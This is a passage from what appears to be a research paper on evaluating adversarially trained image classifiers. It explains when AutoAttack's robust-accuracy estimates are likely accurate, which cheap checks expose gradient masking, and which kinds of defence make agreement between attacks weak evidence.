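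The small-gap argument works best for a deterministic network of standard design that was made robust by adversarial training, with nothing added afterwards. Gradients are usually informative on such a network, the margin loss measures the right objective, and Square Attack would probably reveal severe masking. Several attacks have searched these models with more iterations or from different starting points and gained little. AutoAttack is therefore unlikely to be off by several points. An error of a few tenths of a point would be easy to miss, and even the network with a proven minimum doesn't rule one out.

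An evaluator can check whether a model belongs in this group. Gradient attacks should beat attacks that use only the model's outputs, and robust accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. If the model is a modified version of another network, the evaluator should also try adversarial examples made for the original. This test takes little compute, and it exposed large errors on both Stable Neural ODE and the front-end models.

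The argument is weaker for mixtures of classifiers, where known errors reach about one point, and for defences with imbalanced gradients, where LAFEAT found errors of similar size. It fails for models that reject inputs, use dummy classes, make random choices, or add a component designed or trained to resist attacks. If another gradient attack agrees with AutoAttack to within 0.1 points on those models, that is almost no evidence that either is right.
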